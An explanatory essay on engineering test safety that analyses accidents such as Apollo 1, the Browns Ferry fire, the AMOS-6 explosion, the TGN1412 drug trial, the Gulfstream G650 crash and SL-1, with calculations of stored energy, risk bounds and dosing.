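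Because the test was not labelled hazardous, nobody prepared emergency procedures for the launch pad, and no fire engine or ambulance waited there. The safety office was supposed to have at least 30 days to review a hazardous procedure, although according to the memo, contractors often allowed it much less. The plugs-out team received 209 replacement pages for its 275-page procedure on the evening before the test. Less than a quarter of the lines on those pages had changed, and the Board did not think the revision contributed to the accident. But a team on such a tight schedule has an obvious reason to prefer a non-hazardous label, which requires no review. NASA's panel thought everyone involved had failed to recognise the danger, and it did not suggest that anyone had acted on this motive.

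The panel also compared who decided whether a procedure was hazardous at seven American rocket and spacecraft programmes and sites. At four of them, safety staff and the people running the tests both made this judgement, while at the other three only the people running the tests did. Safety staff at all seven examined every procedure labelled hazardous. When specialists review only those procedures, they can catch a safe test wrongly labelled hazardous, but a dangerous test wrongly labelled safe may go ahead without any of them seeing it. The builders of the Titan rocket avoided this problem by having safety staff check all procedures for possible hazards.

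The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *NASA Response to Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* (1968) describes changes NASA made after the fire. NASA defined every test in pure oxygen as hazardous, severely restricted flammable material in the cabin, began developing a hatch that opened quickly, and required rescue equipment at the pad. It also set up a flight safety office, independent of the people managing the flights, to review design, manufacturing and testing. The new definition would have classified the Apollo 1 test as hazardous, but it added only one kind of test to those already recognized as dangerous. The independent office was the more general remedy, because its staff could notice a danger that nobody had listed yet.

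### How the test differed from flight

Air at sea level has a pressure of about 14.7 psi, of which oxygen supplies about 3.1. In space, the Apollo cabin would contain pure oxygen at about 5 psi. During the plugs-out test it contained pure oxygen at 16.7 psi, more than three times the pressure in flight and more than five times the oxygen pressure in ordinary air. Pure oxygen also lacks the nitrogen that absorbs some of a fire's heat in air.

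The low pressure used in flight was impractical on the ground. A cabin on the launch pad must be kept slightly above atmospheric pressure so that air doesn't leak in. If it contains only oxygen, the crew sit in far more oxygen than they will need in space, both in a rehearsal like this one and on launch day.

Engineers had chosen the wiring's Teflon insulation partly for its resistance to fire. Their tests in oxygen at 5 psi had shown that an electrical overload could melt individual wires in a bundle without starting a sustained fire. However, tests at 16.5 psi showed that sparks from an electric arc could ignite material several inches away. Rubbing or pressing Teflon against metal easily damaged it, which could expose the wire and cause such an arc. The overload tests were good evidence only about one type of fault at one pressure, so they were a weak basis for judging the fire risk in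 the cabin on the launch pad.

The rehearsal may not have needed oxygen at all. With air in the cabin, engineers could still have checked for electrical interference, and the astronauts could still have practised their escape. In October 1966 NASA had tested the whole spacecraft with people aboard and ordinary air in the cabin. The case for oxygen was that a final rehearsal should copy the launch as closely as possible, since faults can arise from combinations of systems that work well separately. In this test, however, the oxygen added little to the interference check or the escape practice, and it made a small electrical fault deadly.

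Engineers could have studied the danger of fire without endangering anyone. After the accident, they fitted a full-size mock-up with the same arrangement of flammable materials and ignited it with a hot wire. The fire lasted about as long as the real one, and the pressure rose in much the same way. NASA concluded that full-scale tests represented the danger realistically, whereas laboratory tests on small samples could mislead.

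### What past successes could prove

NASA had two arguments for thinking a fire unlikely. The first was that a fire needs oxygen, fuel and a source of ignition. According to the Senate report that NASA reproduces, officials believed that they had eliminated every source of ignition and that this was enough. The reasoning is valid, but oxygen and fuel were both plentiful, so the crew's safety depended on there being no mistake anywhere in the wiring of a complicated machine.

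The second argument was that nothing had gone wrong before. In the altitude chamber, technicians had filled this cabin four times with pure oxygen at higher than sea-level pressure, for a total of 6 hours and 15 minutes. NASA's panel noted that this was two and a half times as long as the cabin had spent pressurised with oxygen before the fire in the plugs-out test.

A short calculation shows how little this proves. Suppose fires start at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through t hours without one is then e^(−λt). To find the highest rate that the chamber tests leave plausible, one can ask which λ would have given the cabin only a 5 per cent chance of surviving them:

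e^(−6.25λ) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0/6.25 = 0.48 fires per hour.

The upper limit on the fire rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is 0.48 per hour. At that rate, the chance of a fire in a test lasting 2.5 hours is 1 − e^(−0.48 × 2.5), or 70 per cent. A cabin with that chance of burning in the plugs-out test would still have had a one in twenty chance of passing all the chamber tests. Counting from the start of the oxygen purge, nearly four hours before the fire, would raise the upper limit on the chance of a fire to 84 per cent.

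The 70 per cent figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. Someone who thought all values of λ equally likely before the chamber tests would afterwards put the chance of a fire in the next 2.5 hours at 29 per cent. Most engineers would reasonably have expected a lower risk from the start, but their confidence would then have come mainly from that expectation rather than from the tests.

Showing that a danger is small takes far more experience. Ruling out a one in a hundred risk takes about 300 trials without a fire, which would be about 750 hours for a 2.5-hour test. Ruling out a one in a thousand risk would take about 7,500 hours, or more than ten months of continuous testing.

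NASA could also point to its six Mercury and ten Gemini missions with astronauts aboard, all flown with pure oxygen in the cabin. Sixteen launches without a fire are a better record than four sessions in a chamber, but they are still consistent with a risk of up to 17 per cent per launch, at 95 per cent confidence. Ground tests would strengthen the case. If each of the 16 spacecraft had also spent 20 hours on the ground in high-pressure oxygen, for a total of 320 hours, the upper limit for a 2.5-hour test would fall to about 2.3 per cent, which is still a high risk to accept without a fire crew nearby.

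Hours in orbit would help much less, because the cabin pressure there was only about 5 psi. Including Gemini 7 alone would add almost 14 days to the record, but little evidence about oxygen at 16.7 psi.

The calculation also assumes that the older cabins were as likely to burn as Apollo's. Apollo was considerably more complex than Gemini, and its cabin kept changing. North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, released 623 engineering orders after delivering it to NASA. Technicians were still installing and replacing equipment in January, after the last chamber test. Any of this work could damage insulation or add something flammable, so even this spacecraft's own earlier tests were done on a slightly different cabin.

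A record without fires, however many hours it covers, can show that fires are rare but not what happens when one starts. NASA's record was consistent with both a small fire that the crew could put out and a fire that killed them within half a minute. The classification should have depended heavily on which of these to expect, and engineers could have learned this from the mock-up before the rehearsal.

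### Testing for leaks with a candle

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama were looking for air leaks around electrical cables. The cables passed through a wall between a reactor building and a room under the control room. Cables from the whole station came together in that lower room. Nuclear Engineering International explains that the workers were testing a seal so that the ventilation system could keep the right pressure difference between the two spaces. Two of the station's reactors were running at full power, and a third was under construction.

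Workers can find an air leak by holding a flame near the wall and seeing whether it flickers. According to a US Department of Energy safety handbook, the station let the engineer in charge choose the method, and workers had used smoke devices, soap solutions and candles. This time, an inspector found a leak, stuffed pieces of polyurethane foam into the hole, and held a candle about an inch away to check the repair. Air rushing through the gap pulled the flame into the foam and set it alight.

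The fire spread through the wall and along the cables. It damaged more than 600 cables with circuits for safely shutting down one or both reactors, and CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, points out that the whole emergency core cooling system of Unit 1 stopped working. The group believes the accident came close to a meltdown, but the operators kept both reactors cool. The direct damage cost $10 million, and replacing the lost electricity over the next 18 months cost another $200 million. The NRC introduced new fire protection rules as a result.

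The foam was a weakness of the station, and an electrical fault might have ignited it without any test. The candle added an unnecessary hazard. Soap solution also reveals leaks, because escaping air blows bubbles in it, and it cannot start a fire. A planner who compared the methods would have found little reason to choose the candle.

The test also became more dangerous as the work progressed. Each leak the workers sealed increased the pressure difference across the wall, so places that had been airtight began to leak. The larger difference would also have pulled harder on a flame beside any remaining hole. Workers who had used candles safely early on were therefore relying on experience with weaker draughts, much as NASA had relied on tests of a cabin that technicians were still altering.

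The investigators Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) remarked in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* that many things that seemed evident after the fire had not been evident before it. This is a fair defence of the station's designers, who had worked from the knowledge of the 1960s, but a less persuasive defence of holding an open flame an inch from plastic foam.

### Questions for classifying a test

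Both fires show that a list of dangerous activities is not enough to identify hazardous tests. Organisations have good reason to keep one, because it is quick to use and helps different people reach the same answer. But whoever classifies a test should also ask a few questions that apply to any test, and should treat the test as hazardous until someone can answer them.

Whoever classifies a test should count everything present that could burn, burst, fall, move or give a shock, including the tools used for the test. The purpose of a test is a poor guide to these hazards. The planners at Chernobyl regarded their turbine test as purely electrical, although a nuclear reactor was supplying the steam. Apollo 1's rocket had no fuel in it, but its cabin was filled with oxygen at 16.7 psi. At that pressure, a cabin with about 6 cubic metres of free space holds roughly 9 kilograms of oxygen. Plastics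 release about 13 megajoules of heat for each kilogram of oxygen they consume, so this oxygen could support a fire releasing nearly 120 megajoules, about as much as burning three or four litres of petrol.

A review of a planned test should list how the test differs from service, including differences in pressure, temperature, speed, duration, disabled protection and temporary equipment. It should then check whether the existing safety evidence still applies despite each difference. Apollo's overload tests at 5 psi would have failed this check. Temporary equipment is easy to overlook because drawings of the finished system don't show it. On Apollo 1, bundles of wires installed for the rehearsal distorted the cover around the outermost hatch, and the hatch would not latch properly. This did no harm on the day, but a similar distortion could have jammed the hatch.

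The danger of a test depends partly on who is near it, including people who might come to help. At the launch pad, the rescuers' equipment was inadequate against the smoke, and fires broke out on the platforms around the spacecraft. Workers feared that the flames would also ignite the escape rocket, which was mounted on top of the cabin to pull it clear if a launch failed, and that this would destroy much of the launch complex. At Browns Ferry, the risk extended to two working reactors and everyone who depended on their safety systems.

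The planner should time the escape under the conditions that would make it necessary, and compare that time with how quickly those conditions become fatal. Apollo 1's cabin became lethal about 25 seconds after the first report of fire, but five rescuers needed about four minutes to open the hatches. Had the astronauts got out of the cabin, they would still have faced steps, sliding doors and sharp turns along their escape route. An escape drill planned for the end of the rehearsal could not protect them during the hours before it. If nobody can escape fast enough, the test should go ahead without people inside, or under conditions that would give them more time.

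A test's hazard label should specify the conditions it covers, such as "no crew, open hatch, air in the cabin". Any change to those conditions should cancel the label automatically, even if nobody has judged the change dangerous. This would create more work for the safety staff, and if they labelled everything as hazardous, people would soon ignore the label. The Titan builders' practice suggests a way to limit the work, in which a safety specialist reads every procedure briefly and reserves the full review, the emergency teams and the formal approval for tests that need them. For the plugs-out test, the specialist would have had to notice three changes made on the same day in October: the crew, the closed hatch and the oxygen.

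## Limiting what a test can damage

Planners who know that a test is dangerous can often reduce E, the loss in the decision rule if a flaw appears during the test. This usually lowers **fidelity**, which is how closely the test conditions match those of service. It makes sense to consider the four main ways to reduce E in the order below, because a substitute can remove a danger entirely, while building up in steps only limits the harm done before somebody notices the problem.

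| Measure | Example | What the test may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use a less energetic substitute | Fill a pressure vessel with water instead of air | Faults that depend on the real substance |
| Move people and valuables away | Fire a rocket's engines before mounting its satellite | Faults that involve the crew or cargo |
| Test a part before the whole | Load one gas tank on its own | Faults in how the parts affect one another |
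| Build up in steps | Give a new drug to one volunteer first | Faults that appear only at full severity, until the last steps |

### A less energetic substitute

Water and air at the same pressure push equally hard on the walls of a pressure vessel, so a strength test can use either. But if the vessel bursts, compressed air does far more damage than water because it stores much more energy.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a formula for this energy. In ASME's *Stored Energy Calculations for Pneumatic Pressure Test* (2008), the energy that a compressed gas can release by expanding is

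W = PV/(γ − 1) × [1 − (Pₐ/P)^((γ−1)/γ)],

where P is the test pressure, V is the volume, Pₐ is the pressure of the atmosphere (0.101 MPa) and γ is a property of the gas, equal to 1.4 for air. Both pressures are measured from a vacuum. For a liquid, NIST's *NCNR Pressure Vessel Stored Energy Limit Calculation*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses

W = ½βP²V,

where β is the compressibility, the fraction by which the liquid shrinks for each unit of pressure. The liquid shrinks by βPV in all, while the pressure climbs steadily from about zero to P. The pump therefore works against an average pressure of P/2, which gives the formula.

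Suppose a 1-cubic-metre vessel is tested at 10 MPa, about a hundred times atmospheric pressure. If it contains air, PV/(γ − 1) is 25 MJ and the bracket is 0.73, so the stored energy is about 18 MJ, equivalent to 4.3 kilograms of TNT by ASME's conversion factor. If it contains water, with β at 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per pascal, the stored energy is 23 kJ, or about 5 grams of TNT, which is roughly 1/800 of the energy stored in the air.

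Testing with water stores far less energy than testing with air, even if the vessel is poorly filled. If air occupied an eighth of the space when pumping began, it would shrink to little more than a litre at full pressure and store about as much energy as the water. The total stored energy would double, but it would still be about 400 times smaller than in a test with air alone.

ASME's codes for vessels and pipes are the most widely used, according to Inspectioneering's *System Integrity Verification Through Pressure Testing* (2024). *Pneumatic Testing*, by the manufacturer Ward Vessel and Exchanger, explains that the standard test of a new vessel uses water at 30 per cent or more above the rated pressure. The code allows air where water cannot go into the vessel, at a lower basic pressure of 10 per cent above the rating. Workers must raise the pressure gradually to half the test pressure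 and then in steps of about a tenth. For a vessel rated at 7.7 MPa, testing at about 8.5 MPa instead of 10 reduces the stored energy only from 18 MJ to 15. This does little to limit an explosion, so the workers' safety depends mainly on keeping their distance. In February 2009, pipework at a gas terminal under construction near Shanghai burst during a pressure test with gas, killing one worker and injuring others.

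Water has drawbacks too. It weighs a tonne per cubic metre, and Inspectioneering notes that some equipment cannot carry the load of a water test. Water left behind can also spoil some processes, and a water test can miss gaps so fine that only gas escapes through them. When gas is unavoidable, the choice of gas still matters. The procedures of SLAC, a national laboratory in California, allow air, nitrogen or another gas that is neither flammable nor toxic.

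None of these losses affects the main question of whether the walls can bear the pressure, so water is an unusually good substitute. But Inspectioneering warns that a pass shows only that the equipment did not leak during the test, not that it is sound in general or will remain so.

Other substitutes remove the obvious danger but leave another. On 26 July 2007, engineers at Scaled Composites, which was building a spacecraft for Virgin Galactic, ran a "cold flow" test in Mojave, California. They pushed nitrous oxide through part of a rocket motor without igniting the motor. The nitrous oxide tank exploded, killing three people and injuring three more.

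The test left out the fuel and the flame, but nitrous oxide can explode without either. It releases about 1.9 MJ per kilogram when it breaks down into nitrogen and oxygen, more than two fifths of the energy ASME assigns to TNT. California's workplace safety regulator cited the company for failing to inform and train its workers adequately about the hazards of nitrous oxide. Anyone choosing a substitute should check what hazards the remaining substance poses by itself.

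### Moving people and valuables away

The explosion at Mojave would have wrecked the equipment wherever the staff were standing, but it killed people because they were close to it. Process-safety advice from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2013) is to think through the consequences of a failure before a pressure test begins and to keep people out of danger while it runs. When people would only be watching, keeping them away reduces the test's fidelity very little, because cameras and remote valves can do their work.

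Valuable objects, like people, should be kept clear of tests. On 1 September 2016, SpaceX was preparing to fire the engines of a Falcon 9 rocket on its launch pad at Cape Canaveral, a routine check before launch. The rocket exploded while the launch team was loading propellant, and the fire destroyed AMOS-6, a satellite worth about $200 million that was mounted on top. Fortune (2016) reported that Spacecom owned the satellite and Facebook was leasing it. Nobody was hurt, because the pad was clear of people.

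SpaceX ran the investigation with several US government agencies, including NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) (SpaceRef, *SpaceX Anomaly Update 2 January 2017*, 2017). The upper stage had three helium vessels inside its liquid oxygen tank, each with a metal liner wrapped in carbon fibre. According to SatNews (2017), the investigators concluded that one vessel had failed, probably because oxygen had collected in a gap between the liner and the wrapping. The upper stage was lost 93 milliseconds after the first abnormal reading, too quickly for any operator to intervene.

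The engine test was a sensible precaution for the rocket, and the failure on the ground left investigators more evidence than a failure in flight would have. They had ground video, data from the cables connecting the rocket to the pad, and debris to examine.

For the satellite, however, E had become equal to L, the loss in service, because the test could destroy it in the same way that loading the rocket on launch day could. If the satellite had been in a hangar, it would have survived and the test would still have exposed the flaw.

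Mounting the satellite early saved time before launch. If that time was worth $200,000, risking a $200 million satellite to save it made sense only if the chance of an explosion was below one in a thousand. Showing this from experience alone would take about 3,000 tests without an explosion, many more than SpaceX had run. A test with everything in place also checks the connections between rocket and satellite, which is a reasonable argument for mounting the satellite early, but engineers can check most of those connections without loading the propellants.

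A SpaceX explosion in Texas on 18 June 2025 was probably more powerful but did less harm. A Starship upper stage, a much larger vehicle, blew up while SpaceX was preparing it for an engine test. The explosion badly damaged the test site, but SpaceX had cleared the area and nobody was hurt. The stage carried no customer satellite. SpaceX later said the most probable cause was damage, missed by its inspections, to another wrapped pressure vessel, this one holding nitrogen.

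Planners who have moved people away from a test can easily forget that it may still damage the site. A company with only one suitable stand can lose months of work if it loses the stand, even if the vehicle is cheap to replace.

### Testing a part before the whole

Engineers can often learn about a fault by testing one component, with much less risk than by testing the whole system. By October 2016, as Fortune reported, the AMOS-6 investigators had reproduced the failure of a helium vessel by varying the temperature and pressure of the helium, without destroying another rocket or satellite.

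This success came after the accident, when investigators knew roughly where to look. The failure depended on a combination of the vessel's construction, the loading conditions and the extremely cold oxygen around it. A vessel filled with helium in a warm workshop could have passed every test and still failed in the rocket. To catch such a fault beforehand, engineers have to identify the conditions around a part in service and reproduce any that could affect it.

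Testing the parts reduces the number of faults that reach the complete machine. But as the Starship explosion illustrates, a vessel can pass its test at the factory and suffer damage later, during transport or installation, so the complete machine still needs a test with people at a safe distance.

(In computing, the equivalent is to try a change on a copy of a system or on a small share of it, which matters for actions that AI systems propose.)

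### One volunteer at a time: the TGN1412 drug trial

When neither a substitute nor a partial test is enough, testers can still approach the full conditions gradually. Engineers call this **build-up**. They raise the severity of a test in steps and review the results before each one. The US Naval Test Pilot School's manual describes it as moving "from the known to the unknown in an incremental, methodical pattern".

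New drugs require build-up because someone has to be the first human to take them, and no animal reacts exactly as a person does. On 13 March 2006, the research company Parexel gave the drug TGN1412 to people for the first time, in a trials unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. The German company TeGenero had developed it to stimulate T cells, a type of white blood cell, through CD28, a receptor on their surface. Six healthy men received the drug and two received salt water. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes what happened to the six.

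Each man received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram without apparent harm, so the human dose was one five-hundredth of theirs. Such a large margin is useful only if the drug affects both species in similar ways. Researchers later found that some of the human T cells most likely to react carry CD28, while the equivalent cells in those monkeys do not.

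A simple calculation that did not depend on the monkeys would have given a warning. If a drug reaches a concentration C in the blood, the fraction of its receptors that it occupies is about

C/(C + K),

where K is the concentration that occupies half of them. For TGN1412, K was about 1.9 nanomoles per litre. A man weighing 70 kilograms received 7 milligrams, which in about 2.5 litres of blood plasma gives a concentration near 19 nanomoles per litre. The first dose would therefore have occupied about 90 per cent of the receptors. To occupy only 10 per cent, the dose would have had to be about 90 times smaller. The formula ignores how the drug spreads through the body, but a more exact model was hardly necessary to see that this was close to a full dose.

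The timing made the accident worse. Staff started the infusions ten minutes apart, beginning at 8 a.m. Severe headaches began in five of the six men, typically an hour after infusion and never in less than 50 minutes. An hour after the first infusion began, six of the eight volunteers had already had theirs and the seventh was due. If the first warning appears after t minutes and the testers expose a new person every Δ minutes, they will expose about 1 + t/Δ people before they can react to it. Slowing down therefore helps only if the gap between people is longer than the delay before symptoms.

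A headache might not have been enough to stop the trial. The men's blood pressure fell about four hours after infusion, and they became critically ill after 12 to 16 hours. A two-hour gap between infusions might have confined the harm to one man if the staff had taken the early symptoms seriously, but with a gap of a day, the decision to stop would have depended much less on their judgement.

The drug had set off a cytokine storm, in which immune cells flood the body with the chemical signals that cause inflammation. All six men developed lung injury, failing kidneys and abnormal blood clotting, and all needed a form of dialysis. Two had prolonged shock and severe lung failure, and needed intensive support for 8 and 16 days. All six survived, but doctors had to amputate fingers and toes, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006).

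Monitoring was also too slow to keep up with the illness. The trial's protocol provided for blood samples eight hours after infusion, but a private laboratory elsewhere analysed them, so the results were not available as the men's condition worsened. The results showed that lymphocytes, a group of white blood cells that includes T cells, had almost disappeared from the men's blood. A pause between steps should last until harm has had time to appear and the important measurements have come back.

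The UK medicines regulator found that the trial had followed its agreed protocol and used the correct dose, and that the drug was not contaminated. BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* noted that the regulator did not comment on whether testing one volunteer at a time would have been wiser. The regulator's findings helped rule out a manufacturing fault, but following the protocol did not justify its design, which put six men at risk before anyone could learn from the first man's reaction.

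The British government then appointed a group of experts under Gordon Duff, who reported on 7 December 2006 (Royal Statistical Society, 2007). For new and potentially risky drugs of this kind, they recommended giving the first dose to one person and waiting long enough for adverse reactions to develop before dosing anyone else. They thought patients might sometimes be better first subjects than healthy volunteers for drugs that affect the immune system (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). They also wanted a broader approach to calculating doses (PharmaTimes, *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*).

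The European Medicines Agency followed with a guideline in 2007, which it revised ten years later. For high-risk drugs, the guideline introduced a starting dose based on the minimal anticipated biological effect level, the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people. Researchers should estimate this level from all the evidence, including experiments on human cells. If this method and the older one based on harmless animal doses give different starting doses, researchers should normally use the lower one.

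A long interval between volunteers would have spared five of the men at Northwick Park, but only a smaller starting dose could have protected the first. Waiting lengthens the trial but hardly makes it less realistic, since each volunteer still receives the real drug. Researchers can even keep the placebo comparison by starting with two people and giving one of them the placebo.

### Ignored warnings: the Gulfstream G650 crash

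Build-up works only if testers stop when a step produces an unexpected result. On 2 April 2011, an experimental Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a take-off test at Roswell, New Mexico, killing the two pilots and two engineers aboard. Signs of the fault had appeared twice before. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012) shows how the team explained them away.

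The team were measuring how the aircraft took off after an engine failure. They simulated the failure by pulling the right engine back to idle at about 105 knots, then continued the take-off. Their main target was V2, the speed the aircraft was meant to reach by 35 feet above the ground. A lower V2 allows a shorter runway, and Gulfstream had promised that the G650 could take off in 6,000 feet.

The target was impossible to meet safely. On an earlier aircraft, the GIV, engineers had started from the lowest speed at which it could leave the ground and added the speed it would gain while climbing to 35 feet. The result was slightly below the legal minimum for V2, so they used the minimum and worked backwards to the other speeds. The G650's engineers assumed they could do the same. But the rules had since redefined the minimum, and the G650's actual abilities required a higher V2. After the accident,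 Gulfstream recalculated the V2 for that take-off as 150 knots instead of 135.

The mistake had been visible in the test results for months. The aircraft was consistently too fast at 35 feet, and on the day of the accident all 11 completed take-offs exceeded their target speeds by 4 to 12 knots. The team kept changing how the pilot raised the nose instead of questioning the target. Raising it sooner and further would keep the speed down, but it also brought the wings closer to a stall.

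A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The flow then separates from its upper surface and the wing loses lift. Close to the ground, a wing stalls at a smaller angle than it does higher up. Gulfstream had estimated this reduction at 2 degrees, and its lead flight test engineer later revised it to 1.6, but the true value for the accident configuration was as much as 3.25. The team therefore expected a stall at 13.1 degrees and set the warning, which shakes the pilot's control column, to start at 12.3. The right wing stalled at 11.2 degrees, before any warning. (A system meant to prevent stalls automatically was switched off because its software was unfinished.)

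The first warning event came on 16 November 2010, when the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right immediately after lift-off without any command from the pilot. The team decided that he had raised the nose too far, and they repeated the test at once. Afterwards they added a build-up requirement for the pilot, who had to have recent practice before flying the hardest version of the test, but nobody found out how close the aircraft had come to its limits.

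On 14 March 2011 it happened again, with another roll of 8 degrees. The pilots, still in the cockpit, first attributed it to a stall, and the lead engineer also feared one. He then found in the data that the wing's angle of attack had reached 11.5 degrees. A stall near the ground was not expected below 13, so he and a senior test pilot concluded that the aircraft had not stalled. They blamed a sideways disturbance, made worse because a system that damps such movements was off.

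Gulfstream used the predicted stall angle to dismiss the roll, which was evidence that the prediction was wrong. The NTSB found that data from the two events would have been enough to work out the real stall angle, so Gulfstream needed more analysis, not more flights. It had done such analysis after similar rolls in two earlier aircraft programmes.

In early March, Gulfstream had moved the stall warning closer to the predicted stall because the warning kept interrupting the tests. This cut the expected margin under the accident conditions from 1.5 degrees to 0.8. The engineer in charge of aircraft performance that day said she had not known the change was so large. A build-up should preserve its margins as the test becomes more severe, or at least reduce them only after a review.

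The team did have a stop rule, a condition written before the test that requires the testers to halt it. In the briefing, the lead engineer told them to abort if the nose rose to 11 degrees during the initial part of the take-off. But the limit was not on the test cards, and people disagreed about how long the related 9-degree target applied. Nobody on the ground was assigned to monitor the limit. Two take-offs before the accident, the nose reached 11 degrees half a second after lift-off. An engineer on the ground said the angle was a little high, but the lead engineer aboard thought the run was an improvement.

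On the final run, the pilot did not pause at 9 degrees of pitch, as he had on earlier ones. The aircraft stalled as it left the ground, its right wingtip struck the runway, and it slid into a concrete structure that ruptured a fuel tank. The impact was survivable, and three of the four people aboard had left their seats before smoke and fire killed them.

Gulfstream had classified the test as high risk, but it neither told the airport when such tests would happen nor asked the fire crew to stand by, although a fire officer had offered to arrange this. The first fire engine arrived about four minutes after the aircraft came to rest. The NTSB thought a faster response might not have saved anyone. It is also unclear whether both engineers needed to be aboard. The second engineer was new to these tests and seemed mostly passive during them, and five colleagues were already following the aircraft's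 data from a trailer near a closed runway.

Schedule pressure made this harder to correct. Gulfstream wanted the G650 certified by the third quarter of 2011. Delays had compressed the test programme, and on 31 March the FAA sent a letter criticising the "overly aggressive schedule". The lead engineer had finished a draft report on the aircraft's minimum take-off speeds only about a week before the accident, and his supervisor had not yet reviewed it. Those data could have exposed the mistake in V2, but Gulfstream had no checkpoint that required someone to compare them with the targets before testing continued.

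The NTSB gave the probable cause as a stall resulting from the mistaken speeds, the increasingly aggressive attempts to meet them and the poor investigation of the earlier rolls. It treated the schedule as a contributing factor, though the title of its press release, *Aggressive Test Flight Schedule, Overlooked Errors Led to Stall and Crash*, mentions the schedule first. Gulfstream accepted full responsibility but denied that schedule pressure had contributed, while conceding that an "ambitious" timetable might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions. Both warnings had no effect because of that reluctance, so Gulfstream conceded most of the NTSB's point about the schedule.

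Skipping the analysis did not save time either. Gulfstream suspended this type of testing until December 2011 and received its certificate in September 2012, about a year later than planned. The naval test pilots' manual has a better rule for unexpected results, which is to stop testing until someone has analysed and explained them. The explanation should account for the measurements without relying on the prediction they contradicted.

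### When a safer test is good enough

Test engineers have a serious objection to many of these precautions. A safer test is usually less realistic and may miss the one flaw that matters. If it does, the owners put the system into service with too much confidence, and a larger accident can follow.

The decision rule shows how much realism is worth giving up. Suppose a realistic test finds a flaw with probability d₁ and loses E₁ when it does, while a safer one has the values d₂ and E₂. If the two tests have similar costs and added hazards, the safer one is better when

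d₂/d₁ > (L − E₁)/(L − E₂).

With L = 100, E₁ = 40 and E₂ = 5, the right side is 0.63, so the safer test is the better choice even if it finds only two thirds as many flaws. But if the realistic test would lose only 5 and the safer one nothing, the threshold is 0.95, and a modest loss of realism is enough to make the safer test worse. So engineers are right to insist on realism when people and valuables are out of the way.

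Often both tests can be run, and the choice is which to run first. Suppose a system has a one in ten chance of a flaw, the safer test finds 60 per cent of flaws, and the realistic test finds 95 per cent of those that reach it, with a loss of 40 each time it does. Running only the realistic test has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.95 × 40, or 3.8. Running the safer test first reduces this to 1.8, including losses in the safer test itself, and raises the share of flaws found from 95 to 98 per cent. The saving has to cover the cost of the extra test, which it easily does when the realistic test would put an aircraft's crew or a human volunteer at risk.

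These calculations need an estimate of d₂, and a single number may not show what the safer test leaves out. It is more informative to identify the physical process that would cause the failure and check whether the safer test reproduces it. Water in a pressure vessel reproduces the force on the walls almost perfectly. The monkeys given TGN1412 did not have the reaction that made it dangerous in humans, so even a much larger safety margin based on them would have been a guess.

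Gulfstream had a ground simulator for the G650, but the project's test pilot said the team had not used it to check the take-off speeds because its fidelity was poor. The NTSB thought it was probably good enough to investigate why the aircraft kept exceeding V2. The NTSB has the better argument, because even a rough model of how an aircraft accelerates and climbs can reveal an error of 15 knots.

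The simulator would probably not have revealed the early stall. Investigators later compared a Gulfstream engineering simulation with the accident flight and found a large rolling force on the real aircraft that the simulation did not predict. A simulation cannot show a stall at an angle where its makers assumed there was none. To find the real stall angle, Gulfstream needed wind tunnel tests or more detailed calculations, followed by careful flights with a wide margin.

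Gulfstream had also tried a safer version of the engine-failure test in the air. In February 2011, the pilots reduced the power of both engines equally, so that the total thrust matched that of one engine. This was a reasonable way to study speed and runway length, but it could not show how the aircraft would behave with one engine pushing it sideways. An aircraft that is slipping sideways tends to stall one wing before the other. The February flight still gave useful evidence of a problem, because even the best technique left the aircraft about 3 knots above V2. The pilot suggested that the target speed might need to be higher, but nobody formally considered the suggestion.

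## Preparing a system for a test and restoring it afterwards: SL-1 and Three Mile Island

Reducing E protects people while a test is running, but the three men who died at SL-1 were reassembling the reactor before a measurement. Such work needs its own precautions because a partly assembled machine can lack protections that it has both in service and during the test.

### The night of 3 January 1961

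SL-1, short for Stationary Low Power Reactor No. 1, was the prototype of a small plant meant to supply heat and electricity to remote military bases. Its operators shut it down on 23 December 1960 for maintenance and planned to restart it on 4 January. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's investigating board, the only core work planned during the shutdown was inserting the 44 wires. After the restart, neutrons would make the cobalt in the wires radioactive, most of all where the chain reaction was strongest.

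To reach the core, the crews had to move shielding blocks, fill the reactor vessel to the top with water and remove the control rod drives, the machinery that moved the rods. *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* (Tardiff, 1962) describes the work shift by shift. The night shift started after midnight on 3 January. The day shift, supervised by Combustion Engineering's staff, had inserted the wires by 4 p.m. The board found that the rods had been disconnected before the day shift arrived, although Idaho National Laboratory's history attributes that step to the day shift. The evening shift then had to pump the water down to its usual level, put the drives back and replace the shielding. Its crew consisted of a shift supervisor, an operator who also worked as a mechanic, and a trainee.

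A toothed metal bar, the rack, ran from each control rod up through the lid of the vessel. To reconnect a drive, an operator attached a lifting tool to the top of the rack, raised the rod a few inches and fixed a C-clamp to hold it there. He removed the tool, fitted a washer and nut, attached the tool again and lifted the rod slightly to free the clamp. General Electric concluded that the nut, washer and tool were all on the central rack when the reactor exploded, and that two men were standing on the lid. The crew had therefore probably reached the last lift, which needed only a couple of inches, but the rod rose to 20 inches.

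By General Electric's estimate, the reactor became critical with the rod at 16.7 inches. At 20 inches its reactivity was about 2.4 per cent, more than three times the amount that makes a reactor prompt critical. The power then grew as

P(t) = P₀e^(t/T),

with T about four milliseconds. At that rate, power takes T × ln(19,000/3), or 35 milliseconds, to rise from the reactor's working level of 3 megawatts to the peak of about 19,000. (The four milliseconds that Idaho National Laboratory gives for the burst is probably T, the time in which power grew 2.7 times.) Steam then forced water out of the core. The chain reaction needed that water to slow its neutrons, so the power collapsed.

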